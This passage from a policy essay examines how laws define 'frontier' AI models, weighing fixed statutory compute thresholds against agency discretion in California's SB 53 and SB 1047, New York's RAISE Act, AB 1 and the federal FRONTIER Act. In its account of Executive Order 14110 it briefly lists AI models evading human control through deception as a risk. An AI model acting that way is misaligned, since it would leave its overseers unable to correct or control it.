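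Real experts are far less sure of the chances of harm, as Heim and Koessler admit. Somebody therefore has to decide whether the law should cover models until there is evidence that they are safe, or leave them alone until there is evidence that they are dangerous. This choice is also a value judgment, because it determines who bears the consequences of a mistake, and the uncertainty makes it a larger part of the decision.

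Other parts of the definition are mostly technical, such as how to estimate the operations in a training run. Some of the precision has neither a technical nor a moral basis, because someone has to pick a number. Nobody can explain why the threshold is 10^26 rather than 1.1 × 10^26, and Arnold and Bernardo compare this to setting a speed limit at 65 miles per hour rather than 66. But the choice between 10^26 and 10^25 is both technical and a value judgment, and you can't tell from the number alone how much of each went into it.

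### What a vote on the number is worth

Few legislators could say what 10^26 operations amount to, so it is doubtful that their vote adds much legitimacy. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw thinks that specific statutory wording does little for accountability in general. In a passage Schoenbrod quotes, Mashaw points out that voters don't read bills, that legislators vote on a whole bill with all its compromises, and that voters choose between candidates on their general leanings. The Clean Air Act is hundreds of pages long, and much of it is too technical for most citizens. Schoenbrod replies that voters don't need to read bills, because they hear about the floor debate and local papers report how their representative voted.

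That is a good reply when legislators fight over the number, but in SB 53 the amendment that eased the burden changed the revenue figure, which any legislator understands. The compute threshold of 10^26 operations was carried over from President Biden's executive order.

However, legislators only need to know which companies the law will cover, and experts can tell them that even if they don't know what an operation is. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a July 2025 press release from Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, credits the bill's new transparency provisions to the recommendations of an expert group that the Governor had convened.

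But the threshold's effect changes after the vote. A legislator who voted for 10^26 operations in September 2025 could reasonably have expected it to cover the leading models. By December 2026 Kaplan had disclosed that most of that year's Claude models fell below it, though no legislator had voted to exempt them. People could understand what they would get from a 90% cut in car emissions, but they can't learn what a model can do from a threshold of 10^26 operations, and the threshold's connection to capability weakens each year.

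Schoenbrod himself insists that legislators bear little responsibility for inaction, and therefore that Congress does not approve agency rules by leaving them alone. The same reasoning applies equally to a statutory threshold that nobody revises, even though voters could in principle blame legislators for failing to amend it.

The claim that legislators must make each value judgment themselves is also open to dispute. Schuck (1999), in *Delegation and Democracy*, a comment on Schoenbrod, argues that how much to delegate is itself a fundamental policy choice that companies, advocacy groups and the White House openly fight over. California's legislators treated it as one in 2025, when they removed a rulemaking power from SB 53. Schoenbrod answers that ordinary voters care whether a bill helps them, not whether it delegates, and that they rarely get to choose between a candidate who delegates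 and one who doesn't. He is probably right about voters, but they are unlikely to follow compute thresholds any more closely than delegation.

Schuck also thinks accountability to voters is only one good among several, along with public participation, careful deliberation and competence, and that legislators may even be too accountable. Members who face re-election soon tend to neglect problems that require sacrifice now for a later benefit. His examples were pensions and global warming. Catastrophic risk from AI poses the same problem, because companies bear the cost of a precaution immediately and nobody notices if it works.

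### The case for agencies

*Prodelegation: Why Administrators Should Make Political Decisions* (Mashaw 1985) concedes that the decisions are political, and so accepts much of the case for legislatures while rejecting its conclusion. Voters elect the president as well as Congress, and the president appoints agency heads. When statutes give agencies broad powers, a new administration can act on what it promised. In a later book, Mashaw argues that this flexibility makes government more responsive to voters than a strict rule against delegation would.

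An agency must also put its rule through notice and comment, give reasons for it, and defend it in court if someone sues. Notice and comment does not apply to legislatures, and California's legislators did not have to explain why they chose a revenue threshold of $500 million rather than $300 million.

Schuck goes further and calls the agency the place where public participation is often "most accessible, most meaningful, and most effective". Commenting on a rule costs less than lobbying Congress. People can tell how a law will affect them only once the agency commits itself to the details, among which Schuck lists the exact definitions it will use. The people affected also know things that legislators didn't. A start-up could point out, for example, that a proposed way of counting compute would include its failed experiments in the finished model's total. Schuck adds that courts, Congress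 and other institutions watch American agencies closely and routinely shape what they do.

Economists have formally modelled some of the same considerations. Dovis, Kirpalani and Sublet build their model from three factors: how far the policymaker's preferences differ from society's, how often circumstances change in ways that reward flexibility, and how polarised the political factions are. In AI, circumstances often change in such ways. It is more doubtful that an agency's preferences would match the public's.

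Mashaw also argues that delegation is one way out when majority voting produces no stable choice. Suppose three legislators are choosing a measure for the definition. Ortiz prefers compute, then capability, then company spending. Park prefers capability, then spending, then compute. Quinn prefers spending, then compute, then capability. Compute beats capability by two votes to one, capability beats spending, and spending beats compute, so the votes form a cycle. Schoenbrod replies that preferences in Congress mostly run along a single line from liberal to conservative, and that such preferences don't produce cycles.

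Both of them may be right about frontier models. Compute thresholds can be ordered from low to high, and someone who wants 10^25 will usually prefer 10^26 to 10^27, so a majority can settle on a number in the middle. The possible measures, of which compute is one, have no such order. The argument therefore gives legislators some reason to delegate the choice of measure, but very little reason to delegate the number.

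### Elections, comments and information

Voters have only weak control over an agency through the president. Schoenbrod observes that presidents don't have to sign agency rules and can disown them, and that voters must take or leave a president's positions as a package. He thinks members of Congress are more exposed to voters, because if 5% of a district's voters move to the challenger over a local issue, the margin changes by ten points. But a start-up's founders and employees know when a threshold burdens them and may well live in the same district, whereas the future victims of a cyberattack are spread across the country and don't know they will be harmed. Electoral pressure may therefore make legislators much more attentive to the burdens of a wide definition than to the risks of a narrow one.

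Responsiveness to elections also leads to policy reversals. *Administrative States*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, warns that after a new election "presidential administration may cannibalize itself". In less than three years, federal policy on frontier models has gone from Biden's 10^26 threshold to no definition and then to a secret one. Presidents made those changes by executive order. An agency would need longer to undo a rule, because repeal, like adoption, requires notice and comment. Mashaw could fairly say that some of this is democratic, since voters chose a president with other priorities. But a company that buys chips for training runs two or three years away can't plan around such reversals.

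Public participation in rulemaking is weaker than Schuck suggests, at least on this subject. Anyone may comment on a proposal about counting synthetic training data, but a comment that could change an official's mind takes technical knowledge and probably several days of work. Large developers pay people to write such comments, while a hospital that might be hacked using a model probably doesn't and may never hear of the proposal.

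Another issue is who holds the evidence. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that outsiders cannot see what goes on inside AI companies, and announces plans to give independent evaluators much the same access as its own risk assessors. Giving evaluators access doesn't guarantee that the public will see the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The evaluators could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

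An agency that based a definition on evidence like that would struggle to give reasons that anyone could check, and agencies get much of their legitimacy from giving reasons. A legislature would have the same difficulty, and it has fewer specialists. But it can pass a law requiring companies to show their figures to an agency in confidence. Officials could then correct a mistaken estimate of a company's compute without waiting for the company to volunteer the correct figure.

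### Lobbying and capture

An agency is captured when it comes to serve the industry it regulates, which can happen without corruption. Officials who depend on five or six companies for data, meet the companies' staff every week and seldom hear from anyone else may gradually adopt the companies' views. Schoenbrod thinks delegation favours insiders generally, and notes that Standard Oil supported one of the major delegations of the New Deal.

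Yet the same companies also lobby legislatures. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that California's lawmakers weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry. Lobbying can also change the definition itself, as it did with SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the Senate's version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also any model trained with enough compute that it should perform as well as a 10^26-operation model from 2024. The second clause might well have covered Model A, which was trained efficiently. After opponents argued that the bill would stifle innovation, the Assembly removed that clause and required instead that a covered model cost more than $100 million to train, which excluded Model A because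 its training cost only $7 million.

In October 2026, Anthropic's draft of a federal safety bill leaked. Safety advocates said it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The episode can support either side. A company had drafted a bill about itself and was circulating it privately, but once the text was out, opponents with quite different worries attacked it within days.

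A bill that is advancing attracts reporters and organised opponents, while few agency rules do. But an agency has to answer comments on a public record, whereas a legislator can accept a lobbyist's wording without ever disclosing its source. A concession in a statute is also harder to undo, so for a numerical threshold that needs frequent revision, lobbying of legislators is at least as serious a worry as capture of agencies. The worst arrangement is an agency that keeps both its definition and its evidence secret, because opponents then have little basis for challenging the definition and courts have little to review.

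*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that government authorise several private bodies, instead of a single regulator, to certify developers that choose to take part. Those developers would get protection from lawsuits over their users' misuse. Competition between these bodies might make the whole system harder to capture. But developers would choose their own overseers, so nearly all the democratic legitimacy would have to come from the government's decision about which bodies to authorise.

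### Aims for legislators, means for agencies

One compromise is for legislators to set a law's aims and for an agency to choose the means. Candeub (2021) offers a theoretical basis for this, arguing that any grant of power leaves the executive some discretion, so delegation is a matter of degree. On his view, Congress should make the big decisions and the executive should make the smaller ones that carry them out.

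This works when people can check whether the means serve the aim. Suppose a statute covers models that can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon, and an agency exempts models trained with fewer than 10^24 operations because none of them has shown that ability in tests. If one of them does so next year, the exemption is clearly too broad and the threshold should be lowered.

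The argument for letting an agency update a threshold fails when the statute doesn't say what the threshold is supposed to hold constant. Suppose legislators had written in 2023 that the law covers "the most advanced and dangerous models", set the threshold at 10^26 operations of training compute and told an agency to keep it current. The agency would by now have lowered the threshold a long way if it read this as an instruction to keep covering equally dangerous models, but raised it if it read this as an instruction to cover only the most advanced ones.

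Both agencies could truthfully say they had updated a technical figure, but each would also have chosen the law's aim by deciding whether to raise or lower that figure.

Arnold and Bernardo suggest a purpose clause to keep an agency within bounds. In their example, updates may extend only to models that are the most advanced in at least one domain *or* that substantially increase the risk of a named harm. Of the two hypothetical models, the agency could cover Model A, which is dangerous, and would have to drop Model B, which is neither advanced nor especially risky. But the word "or" lets the agency choose which criterion to apply, so it could comply with the clause by covering only the most advanced models and never cover Model A.

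Legislators could close the gap by saying which aim takes priority when the two conflict. They might require the agency to keep covering models with a certain dangerous ability even if this brings in hundreds of developers, or forbid it to cover more than about twenty developers even if some dangerous models are left out. Voters could understand either rule, and a rival candidate could attack it. A vote on such a rule would meet Schoenbrod's demand for responsibility better than a vote on a threshold of 10^26 operations does, and the rule's meaning would last longer. Passing one would be politically difficult, because a vague aim lets people who want different things vote for the same bill.

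### Which public?

The arguments so far take for granted who the voters are. Debates about input and output legitimacy cover who governs and for whom, but Beneš objects in *Input and output legitimacy of the EU revisited* that they leave out the "of the people" in Lincoln's phrase, meaning the people who are governed. This gap matters for frontier models. California has about 39 million people, roughly 0.5% of the world's population, and its legislature writes rules for companies whose models people use almost everywhere. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and her co-authors expect California's decisions to affect AI governance around the world.

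California has a good claim to define the term if the relevant public is the people the law binds, since several leading developers have their headquarters there and the state may regulate business within its borders. Its claim is much weaker if the relevant public is everyone the law protects or fails to protect. For example, a cyberattack that a Californian threshold failed to prevent could harm a hospital in Nairobi, whose residents have no vote for the California Assembly.

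Congress answers to a larger electorate than a state legislature does, but the larger public isn't automatically the right one to decide. Americans are still only about 4% of humanity, and a federal definition could override state law, so Californians might lose protection that their own representatives had voted for.

EU rules can also affect Californians. The EU's threshold is a tenth of the one that California and New York use (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*), so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations falls between the two. If its developer sells one version everywhere, Californians will use a model shaped by a threshold that European institutions chose.

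How much this matters depends on the duty the law imposes. If California makes a company publish a safety plan, people abroad can read it and lose nothing. If a state could stop a release, it would be deciding for everyone who wanted the model, so it would need a stronger claim to represent them.

People outside the electorate have no input, so for them a definition's legitimacy has to come from throughput and output. Schmidt makes a similar point about the EU, whose own institutions rely mainly on consultation and results while most electoral input stays at the national level. Agencies have one advantage over legislatures for foreigners, because anyone in the world can send a comment to a US agency and the agency must respond if the point is significant, while legislators can safely ignore letters from abroad.

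## Definitions fixed in statute: California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have each put the definition of a frontier model in a statute. California's SB 53 came first, in September 2025, and Ziosi and her co-authors credit it with inspiring the other two. The enacted text in AGORA has three definitions, each built on the one before:

- A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.
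- A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained a frontier model, or has begun to, and has used or intends to use that much computing power on it.
- A large frontier developer is a frontier developer whose gross revenue in the previous calendar year, added to that of its affiliates, was over $500 million.

Because the definition includes computing power that a developer intends to use, a company that starts a training run planned for 3 × 10^26 operations is a frontier developer from the first day.

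A frontier developer must also have used the computing power itself, or intend to, which protects companies that adapt other people's models. Suppose a small firm downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and spends another 10^23 adapting it to legal work. The count for a model includes the original training run, so the adapted model is probably still a frontier model. But the firm itself used only 10^23, so it does not seem to be a frontier developer or to have a frontier developer's duties. The rule on affiliates, by contrast, widens the law's reach, because a laboratory that trains a frontier model and has no revenue is still "large" if a company with $2 billion in revenue controls it.

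Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents and publish a short report with each new frontier model that covers details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Large frontier developers must also publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally. Most of the law's requirements therefore apply only to developers that meet both the compute and revenue thresholds, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted. At the time, only a few models exceeded 10^26 operations.

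Like any law with a threshold of 10^26, SB 53 misses Model A, the cheap model with the dangerous hacking ability, and covers the outdated Model B. Model B's developer stays a frontier developer indefinitely, because the definition covers anyone who "has trained" such a model and has no expiry date. In practice the burden is fairly light, because unless the company is large, it has little to do until it releases another frontier model or has an accident.

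### The power legislators took out

The July 2025 version of SB 53 had a single category, the "large developer", and still gave the Attorney General power over its definition, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Until the end of 2026, the term would have meant anyone who had trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General's regulation would have defined the term, and the statutory threshold would have applied only if there was no regulation yet. The Attorney General could then have updated the definition every year.

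This was a broad power, since a new definition could have used a different measure. The expert group that Governor Newsom had convened advised policymakers to make sure that mechanisms exist to update the numbers and "also to change the metrics altogether".

But the Attorney General's definition had to apply to well-resourced developers at the frontier. If the Attorney General found that developers with fewer resources, or developers well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk, the bill required a prompt report to the Legislature with a proposal for dealing with them. Covering such developers, including Model A's, would have taken a new act. The enacted law's section on updating definitions has no such reporting duty. The law includes only the Legislature's own finding that more legislation may be needed in the future.

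Legislators struck the power in the amendments of 5 September 2025 as a concession to the bill's opponents. The September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists those opponents. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which both represent technology companies, opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed it unless it was amended. The committee did not record which of them had objected to this power, or why.

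One possible ground is that under the July version only the Attorney General could sue for penalties, so the same official would have decided whom the law covered and then taken them to court. Another is that a company planning a training run in 2025 could not have known which rule would apply to it in 2027. But Californians elect their Attorney General, so the usual complaint about delegation, that it hands value judgments to people who never face the voters, was weaker here than it would be for almost any other agency.

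The speed of the change also reflects poorly on the legislative process. The committee heard the amended bill on 11 September and the Assembly passed it the next day. The committee warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions, because the amendments "went into print late last week". An agency could not have moved that fast through notice and comment.

Another amendment on the committee's list has mattered at least as much. The July text applied a large developer's duties to all its foundation models, though the developer could explain in its safety plan why some of them posed no material catastrophic risk. In September legislators excluded every foundation model below the compute threshold. A company with a single training run above 10^26 operations would have had to report critical incidents involving any of its foundation models under the July text, but the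 enacted text requires it to report only those involving models above the threshold. This excludes most of the Claude models released in 2026.

### A duty to recommend

Legislators replaced the Attorney General's power with a requirement that the Department of Technology recommend changes to the three definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The Department must aim for a definition of "frontier model" that applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", and a definition of "large frontier developer" that applies to well-resourced companies.

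Updates to California's definition are meant to keep it covering the most advanced models, not every model as dangerous as the ones that worried legislators in 2025. If the leading developers all moved to training runs of 10^28 operations, the Department could properly recommend a higher threshold, even though models just under it would be more dangerous than anything SB 53 covered at first. If developers reach the frontier with fewer operations, as Anthropic apparently has, the Department should recommend a lower threshold or a different measure.

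The statute lists five things for the Department to take into account:

1. thresholds in international standards and in federal law, guidance or regulations
2. the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
3. whether developers can tell before training or release that the law will cover them
4. how simple it is to work out who is covered
5. whether people outside the company can check the answer

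The Department must also align its recommendations with any definition in a federal law or regulation, as far as that fits the purposes of SB 53. There is little to align with for now, because President Trump's order leaves the definition to a classified test that a state agency could hardly copy.

Factors 3, 4 and 5 all favour a compute threshold over a capability test. The Assembly committee wrote that the Department may recommend criteria based on what models can do, and a good capability test would identify Model A. But Model A's developer could not have known the result before training, the testing would be complicated, and outsiders could not repeat it without access to the model. If the Department applied these factors literally, it would probably recommend another compute threshold, perhaps with a different test of company size, and would still miss Model A.

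On its page about the duty, the California Department of Technology invited anyone to submit views on the three definitions and warned that it might publish every response under the sender's name. It promised to review only responses received before 1 June 2026. The attack on Hugging Face came in July and Kaplan's disclosure in December, so two of the most relevant pieces of evidence about the definition came too late for public comment. As of August 2026, the State of California's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed a due date for the first set of recommendations but no filing.

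The Department will also hear mostly about models above the threshold. Ziosi and her co-authors describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, by making companies disclose what they know and letting officials check it. But the disclosure duties apply only above the threshold, so officials will be slow to discover if the dangerous models are below it.

Nobody has to act on the Department's recommendations, though the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* credits the arrangement with some adaptability. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that the law's value will depend partly on whether California keeps updating its idea of the frontier. The reporting duty does add a yearly public record. If the Department recommends a lower threshold and legislators ignore it, a challenger can point to the report, which makes inaction a little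 harder to hide. The section doesn't require a vote on each report, which would have done more.

The Office of Emergency Services has a narrow power to make regulations. It may designate federal incident-reporting rules that are at least roughly as strict as California's, and a developer may then comply with those instead. This power can change how a covered company reports incidents but not which companies are covered.

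### New York's change of test

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally used a different test of size. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the version the legislature sent to Governor Kathy Hochul covered only "large developers", meaning those that had spent at least $100 million on compute.

At the chip price used for Models A and B, a single run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million. Almost any developer that trained a frontier model would therefore have been a large developer under New York's original RAISE Act, whatever its sales. The act would have covered a laboratory that had raised $3 billion from investors, spent $400 million of it on compute and sold almost nothing. In California, the same laboratory would not face the heavier duties until its revenue passed $500 million, unless a big company controlled it. Model A's developer, which spent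 $7 million on its training run, would have been outside both laws.

Governor Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In New York, a governor can sign a bill on the understanding that legislators will then pass agreed changes, known as chapter amendments. Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the day California's recommendations are due.

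The amendments brought New York's categories into line with California's. The final text, published by the New York State Senate, requires a "large frontier developer" to publish a safety framework, and the test of size is now revenue instead of compute spending.

The episode shows that a legislature can change a statutory definition in about three months. But legislative leaders and the governor had agreed on the substance before those three months began, and the governor's signature depended on that agreement. The governor had much of the influence over the definition that an agency might have had, without notice and comment.

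New York gave an agency more power than California did. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law and may adopt rules as needed to implement it, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Davis Wright Tremaine calls this authority broad. The power to implement an act doesn't normally include changing a number in it, so the office almost certainly can't replace 10^26 with 10^25. But it could probably settle questions the definition leaves open, some of which affect who is covered.

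Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model, and another quarter of that to generate the artificial text it learned from. If the office ruled that generating the text is part of training, the total would be

9 × 10^25 × 1.25 ≈ 1.1 × 10^26 operations

and the model would be over the line. If the office ruled the other way, the developer would have no duties for it. A court might disagree with either ruling. Still, the office has some room to update the definition at the edges, where California's Department of Technology can only write to the Legislature.

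### What the states gain and lose by copying

Illinois followed California and New York with Senate Bill 315. According to the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), all three states now have laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. AEI considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

States save developers a lot of work when they copy one another's definitions. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out that California and New York require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports and use the same definition of catastrophic risk. A company can write one document for both states and count its computing operations once. A state with few AI specialists also gets a definition that has already been debated elsewhere. Companies have less reason to lobby for the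 weakest version if every version is the same.

New York's law also copies the mistakes in California's, so its threshold misses the same Claude models. If New York had kept its original test, officials could have compared the two laws in operation and seen whether compute spending or revenue better identified the companies that mattered.

Using other governments' choices as evidence raises a subtler problem. California's Department of Technology must consider whether its definitions reflect "widely accepted national and international standards". The 10^26 figure looks widely accepted partly because California took it from President Biden's order and New York then aligned itself with California, but this copying did not test whether the figure was suitable.

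Matching definitions also last only until one state amends its own. If California lowered its threshold to 10^25 operations, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 would be a frontier model in California but not in New York until New York's legislature passed another bill. This is better than leaving each state unable to correct its own mistakes, but companies would lose much of the convenience that justified copying the definition.

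### AB 1, the first attempt at an update

On 7 December 2026, the first day of the new session, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee that analysed SB 53 in 2025, introduced Assembly Bill 1 (AB 1) without waiting for the Department's recommendations. The bill would change both tests. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *RTFB*, an AI newsletter's reading of the bill, that it would lower the threshold for a frontier model from 10^26 to 10^25 operations. According to Bauer-Kahan's own summary, *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026), a large frontier developer would be one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development.

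The spending test fixes the oddest result of SB 53, because the laboratory with $3 billion from investors and almost no sales would count as large. It also handles Model B better. If Model B's developer gave up frontier research and relied on sales of its old product, it would drop out of the "large" category as its research spending fell. Under SB 53, it stays large for as long as the product brings in enough money.

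The lower threshold would cover companies that train many models just under the current threshold. It would also cover smaller companies, which David Sacks objected to in a federal proposal. In California, though, a start-up that spends $14 million on a training run and $40 million a year on research would be an ordinary frontier developer with lighter duties.

Model A is still not covered, because it is at half the new threshold. No definition that legislators in California or New York have considered since 2025 would cover it, apart from a rule covering everyone.

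In November 2026, the Governor of California recommended baseline standards for all AI companies that come close to such a rule. The standards come from *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a state report that four outside experts advised on. As the Governor describes them, they have no compute threshold, so they would cover Model A's developer. They would also cover thousands of companies that pose no catastrophic risk, so much would depend on how little the standards required. Mowshowitz regards AB 1 as carrying out the report's recommendations, but the bill keeps the older approach to scope and applies only to frontier developers.

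Is tenfold enough? Suppose the aim were to keep covering models of the same ability, and efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate. A tenfold cut then makes up for about 15 months of progress, which is almost exactly the time between the signing of SB 53 and the introduction of AB 1. But AB 1 isn't law yet. If it takes as long as SB 53 did, the governor will sign it at the end of August 2027, 23 months after SB 53, and

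6^(23/12) ≈ 31

so the threshold would by then need to fall about thirtyfold. Legislators can of course change the number while the bill is moving. California's stated aim, to follow the frontier, is also less demanding. A threshold of 10^25 would probably cover most of the Claude models that fell below 10^26, though Anthropic hasn't published exact figures.

AB 1 still has to pass both houses. Its prospects look good. Mowshowitz reports that the Speaker of the Assembly is a co-author and that Attorney General Rob Bonta, whose office would have held the power to update the definition under the July 2025 text, is formally co-sponsoring it. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has pledged to move quickly on AI safety legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Bauer-Kahan's summary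 gives the Office of Emergency Services a power to issue emergency orders, but mentions no power for any agency to change the definitions. On that evidence, the next update will need another bill. (A companion bill, SB 27, has a higher tier of its own for developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research.)

### Can a legislature keep up?

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy advocacy group, objects that a definition fixed in federal law would fail because Congress amends its laws slowly. A threshold that was sensible when enacted could stay in force for years after everyone involved knew it was wrong.

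A legislature can correct a definition fixed in statute if it returns to the subject often, as California's has. It passed SB 1047 in 2024, which Governor Newsom vetoed, and SB 53 in 2025. In September 2026 Newsom signed two more laws, one on independent organisations that verify the safety of AI systems and one on AI auditors. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued the same month, recounts much of this history, along with executive orders from 2023 and March 2026.

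This is a decent answer for California, but it hardly addresses the objection, which was about Congress. The California senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to none, which is a poor guide to the US Senate, where most bills need 60 of 100 votes to get past a filibuster.

California often legislates about AI, but neither it nor any other legislature has yet changed the figure of 10^26 in a law already in force. AB 1 is the first serious attempt in California, and it comes in unusually favourable conditions. In August, a month after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Bauer-Kahan's main argument for AB 1 is that it's unclear whether SB 53 required anyone to report that attack. A threshold that became outdated without such an incident would attract much less attention.

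A bill to update a definition also tends to pick up other provisions. AB 1 would also place state-assigned evaluators inside the largest developers, shorten the deadline for reporting incidents to 24 hours and create the emergency orders. Some legislators who would accept the 10^25 threshold may oppose the evaluators, and that dispute would delay the threshold. The Attorney General's regulation would have dealt only with the definition.

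The objection becomes much stronger if Congress stops the states from acting. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft that nobody has formally introduced, would override state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). If Congress also set a fixed compute threshold, California could not correct it with a bill like AB 1, no matter how outdated efficiency gains had made the threshold.

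## Definitions delegated to an agency: how much discretion to give

An agency with power over the definition could correct an outdated threshold without waiting for a new law. Since 2023 a president and several groups of legislators have drafted such powers, which differ mainly in how much discretion they give the agency. A president revoked one of the powers described below, a governor vetoed another, and the rest are still bills or drafts. Because none is in force, they have to be judged more on their wording than on experience.

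### A description with a placeholder

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 gave an agency the most discretion. It first described a "dual-use foundation model" as one that was trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters, and performed well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health, or could easily be modified to do so. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws across many targets, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses.

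A company could not reliably tell from this description whether it had to report. The order therefore required the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for reporting and to update them "as needed on a regular basis". *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that the 10^26 threshold was a placeholder until the department set those conditions.

Model A, the cheap model with the dangerous hacking ability, fits the description well because it has about 70 billion parameters and its hacking ability matches the second example. The placeholder definition did not cover it, but the department could have added a test of hacking ability to include it, without asking Congress.

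The department never replaced the placeholder. In September 2024, more than ten months after the order, it proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports and kept the figure of 10^26. The department had not issued a final version when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so its power to update the figure ended before it had used it.

### One number delegated, another fixed

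The May 2024 version of California's SB 1047 was designed to keep up with the technology without an agency. One clause covered any model expected to have "similar or greater performance" on common benchmarks compared with a model trained using 10^26 operations in 2024. It would have continued to cover models with that level of performance even as more efficient training reduced the computation they needed.

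But the clause permanently tied the level of ability to 2024. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a training run costing around $700,000 could reach that level by 2027. The clause also didn't specify who would choose the benchmarks, so a small company would have had to guess whether a court would agree with its choice.

The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), replaced this test with one that split control between the legislature and an agency. From 1 January 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have set the compute threshold and updated it every year. If the agency missed that date, the threshold would have stayed at 10^26 until it acted. A model would also have had to cost more than $100 million to train. The agency could not have changed that figure, which would have risen only with inflation. The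 California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of an earlier version, said the cost floor should reassure developers because it "cannot be altered except by future legislative action".

The cost floor would have limited the agency more than it first appears. At the price used for Models A and B, a dollar buys about 7.1 × 10^17 operations, so

$100 million × (7.1 × 10^17) ≈ 7 × 10^25 operations

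A model trained with fewer operations than that would cost less than $100 million, so the law would not cover it, however low the agency set the compute threshold. If chips improve 1.65-fold a year, a developer could use about 3 × 10^26 operations three years later and still spend less than $100 million. The agency's threshold would then make a difference only if it were above that number. The agency would have the power to raise or lower the threshold, but before long it could only narrow the law's coverage, not widen it.

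The agency's instructions required the opposite. In the June 2024 version, the agency had to target models posing the "greatest risk" of critical harm, which could mean only the few most dangerous. The final text changed this to "significant risk", which includes every model above some level of danger, even cheap ones. Model A, which cost $7 million to train, poses a significant risk, so the agency would have had to target models like it but had no way to cover them.

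Arnold and Bernardo told California's expert group in 2025 that the final draft of SB 1047 had no updating mechanism except the inflation adjustment. The bill's text shows that they were wrong about the compute threshold, but they had a point about the cost floor, which would have excluded capable models that were cheap to train.

### A threshold that only goes up

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the US House in July 2026, and two committees now have it. It starts from a frontier model, again a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and sorts the developers of such models into three tiers:

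- A frontier developer has trained a frontier model or begun to.
- A large frontier developer has also had revenue of more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years.
- A very large frontier developer has had revenue of more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary of Commerce would appoint, "may by regulation increase" any of these numbers. The official *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office also describes only a power to increase them. The Under Secretary must review the numbers at least every two years, publish a decision on whether an increase is warranted, and wait at least 180 days before any change takes effect.

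If an agency can raise the thresholds but not lower them, companies outside the law are protected, because only Congress can bring them in. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office stresses in its announcement that the bill spares "smaller innovators" from red tape. There is also a reasonable democratic argument for the limit. If imposing duties requires the consent of elected representatives, an official needs less of a mandate to lift a duty than to impose one. Some increases would also be sensible, such as adjusting the dollar amounts for inflation.

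However, lifting a duty takes protection away from the public, and under this bill no legislator would have to vote for that.

The limit also fits badly with the bill's criterion for setting thresholds. The Under Secretary must set each threshold to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude the others, taking into account advances in efficiency. Such advances are, on their own, a reason to lower the compute threshold. Yet if the Under Secretary had been in office when Kaplan disclosed that most of the year's Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations, he or she could only have published a finding that no increase was warranted.

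An increase might also be hard to reverse. If the Under Secretary raised the threshold to 10^27 and a model trained with 3 × 10^26 then proved dangerous, it is unclear whether the Under Secretary could restore the old threshold without an act of Congress. Agencies can usually repeal their own rules, but this bill mentions only increases.

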